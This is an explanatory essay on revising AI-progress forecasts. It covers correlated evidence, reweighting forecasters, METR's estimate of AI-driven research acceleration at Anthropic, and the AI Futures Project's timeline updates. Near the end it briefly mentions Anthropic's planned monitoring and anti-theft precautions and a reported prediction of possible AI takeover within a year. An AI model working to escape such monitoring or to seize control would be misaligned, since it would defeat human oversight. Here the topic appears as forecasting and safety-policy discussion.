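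But the questions were not independent. A forecaster who doubts that models will learn mathematics, for example, will be wrong about both MATH and the Olympiad. One way to allow for this is to estimate how many independent questions the four are worth. For n questions whose outcomes all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, four questions count as about 1.3 independent questions (4/3.1). The average question favours the experts by about 2.8 to 1, the fourth root of 65. Counting it 1.3 times instead of four gives 2.8^1.3, or about 4 to 1.

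| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

This discount is a heuristic. Statisticians use the formula to calculate the precision of an average of correlated measurements, and it may not give the right exponent for a likelihood ratio. The 0.7 is also a guess. An exact calculation would need each group's probability that all four results would happen together, which nobody asked for. The figures are also probably the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, while a strict likelihood ratio would use the chance of the exact result.

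The rough answer is still much better than 65. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the apparent evidence, and the experts remain ahead at every setting.

Costa raises a similar problem with his evidence, since so many of his 71 results came from METR that he rates them as equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. (He squares each source's share, adds the squares to get 0.542, and divides 1 by that total.) This figure measures how concentrated the results are among sources, not how correlated they are, but it is a reason not to count each METR result as a separate confirmation.

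### 5. Reweight the forecasters

A forecaster can also use a 4 to 1 ratio to decide how much weight to give each group on the next question. Someone who initially trusted superforecasters and AI experts equally would now give the experts 80% of the weight. If the experts put the chance of some benchmark result at 60% and the superforecasters at 30%, the combined forecast rises from 45% to 54%. With the undiscounted ratio of 65 to 1, the superforecasters' answer would have very little effect, and the combined forecast would be almost 60%.

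These weights should apply only to the kind of question that produced them. The tournament's experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, and accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views about the distant future. A good record of forecasting 2024 benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust someone's benchmark forecasts for 2027, but only a weak reason to trust their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

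Forecasters can also learn, which makes their old records less relevant. By his own account, Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's importance by nearly twice as much as the experts did. If someone weights these superforecasters by their 2022 results and then also raises their forecasts because superforecasters "always guess too low", they penalise them twice and may be correcting an error the superforecasters no longer make.

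Setting a minimum weight is also sensible, because a forecaster who gave a 0.1% chance to one event that happened would otherwise lose nearly all influence, however well they did on everything else.

### 6. Widen the interval and leave room for other explanations

Repeated surprises may mean that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. Suppose only four of the forecaster's last ten 80% intervals contained the result. On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the middle, while one that contains 40% of results extends only 0.52, so the forecaster should make the next interval about 2.4 times as wide.

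If a quantity grows by doubling, the forecaster should widen its interval on a logarithmic scale. An interval of 5 to 9 hours for a time horizon would become about 3 to 14 hours. But if all six misses were on the high side, the main problem is that the middle of the interval is too low. Widening it in both directions would use half the extra room to cover low results that never happen, so the forecaster should first move the middle up and then check how much widening the remaining errors require.

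An interval can also be too narrow because the forecaster never considered the right explanation. *Update more slowly!*, a post on forecasting, gives the example of a woman who says she is psychic and correctly calls three coin tosses. Luck would produce this one time in eight. The result is evidence against luck, but it doesn't favour psychic powers over a two-headed coin or a practised toss, since she would get three right in any of these cases. One reader of the post describes having more than once made the mistake of comparing the explanations they had listed without noticing that the evidence was unlikely under all of them.

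The two-trend calculation can go wrong in this way. If the ECI gains 24 points in a year and the noise is 4 points, the formula favours a trend of 15 points a year over one of 8 by more than 200 to 1. The forecaster becomes almost certain of the 15-point trend, even though a gain that large had only about a 1% chance under that trend.

Reserving some probability for "something else" helps, but the author of *Update more slowly!* warns that a category which can explain anything will eventually seem to explain everything. The remedy is to make it predict something. Suppose the forecaster gives 45% to each trend and 10% to something else, under which any gain between 0 and 40 points is equally likely. Because that prediction is so vague, the category loses probability whenever one of the trends does well:

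| Year's gain | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 84% | 5% |
| 19 | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |

(The figures are rounded.) The last two rows are the gains measured on 8 and 9 November 2026, before and after the release of Fable 5.2. That one release moved "something else" from 8% to 41%, which is too much to conclude from a single model. It suggests that allowing 4 points for noise is too little when a comparison begins or ends on the day of a record. An average over several months would be steadier. If that average stayed well above 15 points a year, the forecaster would have good reason to add a third, faster trend to the list. They would then have to test the trend on later models, because they would have invented it to fit these.

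### 7. Revise capability and use separately

An unexpectedly high test score is evidence about what AI can do. How it should change a forecast about jobs or productivity depends on a second estimate:

chance of the effect = chance AI can do the work × chance that firms use it widely if it can

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will be able to do the work of some occupation by 2030, and a 20% chance that firms will adopt it by then if it can, for an overall chance of 6%. Strong results on realistic tasks raise the first number to 60%. If the second is unchanged, the overall chance doubles to 12%. But if the forecaster has also learned that firms are adopting AI more slowly than expected, and cuts the second number to 10%, the overall chance is still 6%. A forecaster can therefore revise properly after a very surprising benchmark result and end up with the same forecast for the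 economy.

Forecasts of AI test scores have needed different corrections from forecasts of economic effects. Todd's forecasts of test scores were much too low, but he was right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Raising all his AI forecasts by the same proportion would have made the accurate ones worse.

Evidence about use comes from sources such as company revenue, surveys of firms and records of who pays for what. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. That is evidence of rapid adoption among people who build the agents and don't pay list prices, so it should change a forecast about AI research more than one about AI use in hospitals.

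Some evidence affects both estimates. A model that can operate ordinary office software is more capable, and it is also easier to adopt because firms have less to rebuild. The forecaster can raise both estimates, as long as there is a separate reason for each increase.

### 8. Write down in advance what would change the forecast

After a surprise it is easy to decide that the result was never important, or that it changes everything. A forecaster can guard against both by working out the revisions beforehand. Someone who is 88% confident in the faster ECI trend, still assuming 4 points of noise, could record this now:

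| Gain over the next year | New chance of the faster trend |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 21% |
| 8 points | 61% |
| 11.5 points | 88% |
| 15 points | 97% |

A gain of 11.5 would leave the probabilities unchanged because it is exactly halfway between the two trends' predictions. Even if the gain were 8, as the slower trend predicts, the faster trend would still be more probable because the previous year's evidence also counts. A forecaster who finds that absurd has learned, before seeing any new data, that 88% was too confident or that the noise is smaller than 4.

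The note should name the measure precisely. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds benchmarks, which can slightly change old models' scores. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a test, with its own rules and budget. "Astra-level performance on ARC-AGI-3" could mean 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

It also helps to write down results that would *not* change the forecast. A developer who doubts that agents can maintain large programs might decide that new mathematics records would not change their forecast, but that they would raise it from 10% to 50% if an agent maintained a project they know well for three months without help. If they later dismiss such a result, other people can ask why.

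Writing down a forecast makes it possible to measure later surprises. Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is well above Greenblatt's range. It is less clear how far he should revise his forecast, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

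### When the trend bends

Someone who has guessed too low for several years may correct fully just as progress slows, and then guess too high. This has happened on individual tests. After o3's large jump on FrontierMath in December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the best score at the end of 2025 by about 25 percentage points.

Forecasters can overshoot by correcting the same miss twice. Someone who expected a gain of 8 points and saw 15 might raise the expected rate to 15, then add another 7 because they "always underestimate". The new forecast of 22 is 7 points above the trend, so the error is as large as before.

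Another mistake is to treat the current trend as permanent. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration may be temporary because AI companies have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from very small budgets. Suppose a company spends $100 million on ordinary training and $1 million on teaching a model to reason. Multiplying the second amount by ten adds only 9% to total spending, but the next two tenfold increases add 82% and 450%. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, progress will be fast while the increases are cheap and will slow once they become expensive. Popst also notes that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI tools were much help to researchers, so AI's help with research can't have started the acceleration, though it could still be sustaining it.

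The two-trend calculation can allow for such a bend if the forecaster assumes a chance each year that the rate will switch. With a 10% chance of switching in either direction, 88% confidence in the faster trend becomes 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%, before any new results arrive. If the index then gains only 8 points, the chance of the faster trend falls to 47% instead of 61%. The forecaster notices a slowdown sooner but also reacts more to an ordinary bad year.

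A weak year is especially likely after a lucky record. If a model's score is 4 points too high by chance, that year's gain looks 4 points too large, and the next year's will probably look 4 points too small. A weak year right after an exceptional one is therefore poor evidence that the trend has slowed.

A forecaster who finds Popst's argument persuasive could raise the yearly chance of a switch from 10% to 25%. The expected gain for the coming year would then fall from about 13.6 points to 12.8, still far above the pre-2024 rate of 8 points a year.

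## How one forecasting team revised its forecast, and who disagreed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said its forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later it brought them forward by a year or more, mainly because of one METR report about Anthropic. The group explained its reasoning both times, so outsiders can check why it revised the forecasts and where it might have gone wrong.

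### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

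The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was able to include three unreleased models, which The Indian Express reported had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

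METR also calculated the speed-up using models from all developers and got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how well it was doing at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic.

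METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

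One reason to trust that judgement is that METR had not been looking for this answer. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint from uncutnews.ch, includes METR's explanation that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power.

### How 2 became 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much faster progress was because of AI alone, and estimated from METR's report that the answer was 1.7 times. METR's figures lead to about that number by more than one route. Taking 80% of the extra pace on AECI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, the formula is:

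speed-up due to AI = (total speed-up)^(AI's share)

With a total of 2 and a share of 80%, this gives 1.74. Other values that METR's evidence allows give very different answers:

| Total speed-up | If AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

So 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but it combines an uncertain measurement with a guess.

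Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the computers to run it. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported being 12 times as productive. If that were accurate and caused the whole 1.7-fold speed-up, and if progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the power would be about 0.21. Staff who were 1.7 times as productive would then speed up progress by just 12%. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so this calculation only illustrates the difference.

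### The forecasts before and after

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would beat top human experts at nearly every task, and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

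| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

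*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for April's change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because METR's new task suite showed faster growth. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. This second change was a judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

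In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The team's dates moved only slightly earlier, and the team felt somewhat more confident in them. Yet even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

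Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Both can be right, because the July estimate averaged many measures and the new comparison used only one.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, using different values for uncertain quantities. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and discarded the runs that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months away.

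They then also required AI to have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, and the predicted date moved later. The runs that passed the first filter had typically accelerated even more suddenly than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Reaching 1.7 by November is so unlikely in the model that most runs that do so grow explosively, and that growth then continues.

Filtering is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the true course of events is somewhere among the model's runs. But a result to which the model gave under 4% is also evidence that the model itself is wrong. Suppose someone had thought in August that the model was 80% likely to be roughly right, and that if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. If METR's estimate is correct, the odds on the model fall from 4 to 1 to:

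4 × (0.04 / 0.30) = 0.53

That leaves the model with about a 35% probability of being right. If its equation is wrong, it is wrong in every run, so discarding most of the runs can't fix it.

The filter also treats 1.7 as known, although METR could be mistaken. Before the report, the same person's overall chance of such a speed-up was 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%. Suppose METR would reach an estimate this high 60% of the time if the speed-up was real, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the chance rises to about 38%. If METR would reach such an estimate only 3% of the time when the speed-up wasn't real, the chance rises to 67%. Neither result justifies treating the speed-up as certain. All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends mostly on how reliable one thinks METR was in this case.

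Some of the filtered runs also look doubtful because of how much "research taste" AI has in them, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth doing. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training models. Researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this could soon change. For now, METR's finding fits an account in which AI speeds up people's work without having good taste of its own.

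Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model. They considered different settings and changes to its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that the model underestimates how much coding AI helps when it falls just short of an Automated Coder. If so, 1.7 could arrive early even if a Superhuman AI Researcher is more than three months away.

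### Do the other methods confirm it?

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They compared it with five simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
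| Extend the rise in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

Most of the dates are within about a year of one another, but their inputs make this agreement less reassuring. The mid-2028 and December 2027 dates are both based on staff members' reports of their own productivity. Anthropic produced the automation figures. The filtered model depends on METR's estimate, which came largely from Anthropic's data. Davidson's model gives its date only by assuming that AI can keep accelerating its own development through better software, without needing ever more chips, and this assumption is one of the main points in dispute.

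Staff reports are particularly weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and wording. Lifland and colleagues also warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

If the six methods' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the methods count as about 1.3 independent ones (6/4.5) under the formula for related questions. The correlation is a guess, but it would be a mistake to treat the methods as six separate confirmations. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to near-full automation by the end of 2027 and noted that this agreed with other methods. His result repeats one of the six, so it adds little evidence.

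Public models provide a better check. The best score on Epoch AI's own index rose by 19 points in the year to 8 November 2026 and by 24 points in the year to 9 November, compared with a trend of about 15 points a year. Those gains are 1.3 and 1.6 times the trend, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers falls between them. This supports the claim that progress had accelerated, without depending on what Anthropic chose to share. But it does not identify the cause, and it supports a doubling less strongly than a smaller increase.

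### Spending, hiring and catching up

Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI.

Their finding and METR's could both be right. METR excluded faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on researchers, data and small experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR agreed that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, though it thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Part of the disagreement may be over labels, since Anthropic's spending on running its own agents is both an input and a use of AI.

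The forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. If it came from spending and hiring, it will last only while Anthropic can keep increasing them at the new rate, but if it came from AI, better models could make it larger. If AI accounts for only half of a twofold speed-up, the number to put into the filter would be 1.4 instead of 1.7, and 1.4 would have been less surprising under the August model.

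Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leading companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Anthropic gained 12 points a year before October 2025 while the leaders gained 15, a later rate of 23 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only 1.5 times the leaders'. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. But the faster growth continued through the newest unreleased models, which makes a brief spurt less plausible.

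Naam's broader objection is that AI performs much worse on real work than on benchmarks, and METR's estimate is about benchmark-like tasks. Even a true doubling on AECI might therefore mean a smaller gain in the research skills that matter for the 2027 forecast. He also called it irresponsible of Anthropic to redact the best evidence while OpenAI was publishing detailed records. More openness would also help his opponents if their conclusion is right.

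### Anthropic's own account

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above 2x was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

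The number matters to Anthropic because the company has promised specific precautions for a certain level of acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that level as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development much more closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

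McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day METR published. He wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

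Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear fast. It also had a reason to appear slower, because admitting that it had reached a doubling would bring its own safety commitments into force. McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions is some evidence that METR did not badly misread the data, but it is not an independent check on the 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

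### Those who were not surprised

thezvi, who thought others should have revised sooner, made only minor changes to his own forecasts. He points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A later document for a Haiku model, part of Anthropic's line of smaller models, had given about 1.7. These were estimates of total acceleration, not of AI's share, but they meant that 1.9 was a modest increase on what Anthropic had already published.

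His criticism follows from the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. In a later post, thezvi asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Anyone who thought it would probably confirm the company's figures should have made most of their revision before reading it. The documents he cites appeared after the August forecast, so they don't show that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made it carelessly, but they suggest that the forecasters could have started revising in September. An outside check was still useful because Anthropic's earlier figures were self-reported.

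The speed-up did not surprise thezvi, but he was no more confident about 2027 than the AI Futures Project. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year slightly below 50%. Others revised their forecasts further. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in 2025 that AGI was not close, also revised his dates.

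The forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for this in September. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such a system, nobody will be able to score the forecast as it stands. Lifland and colleagues could prevent this by recording now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.
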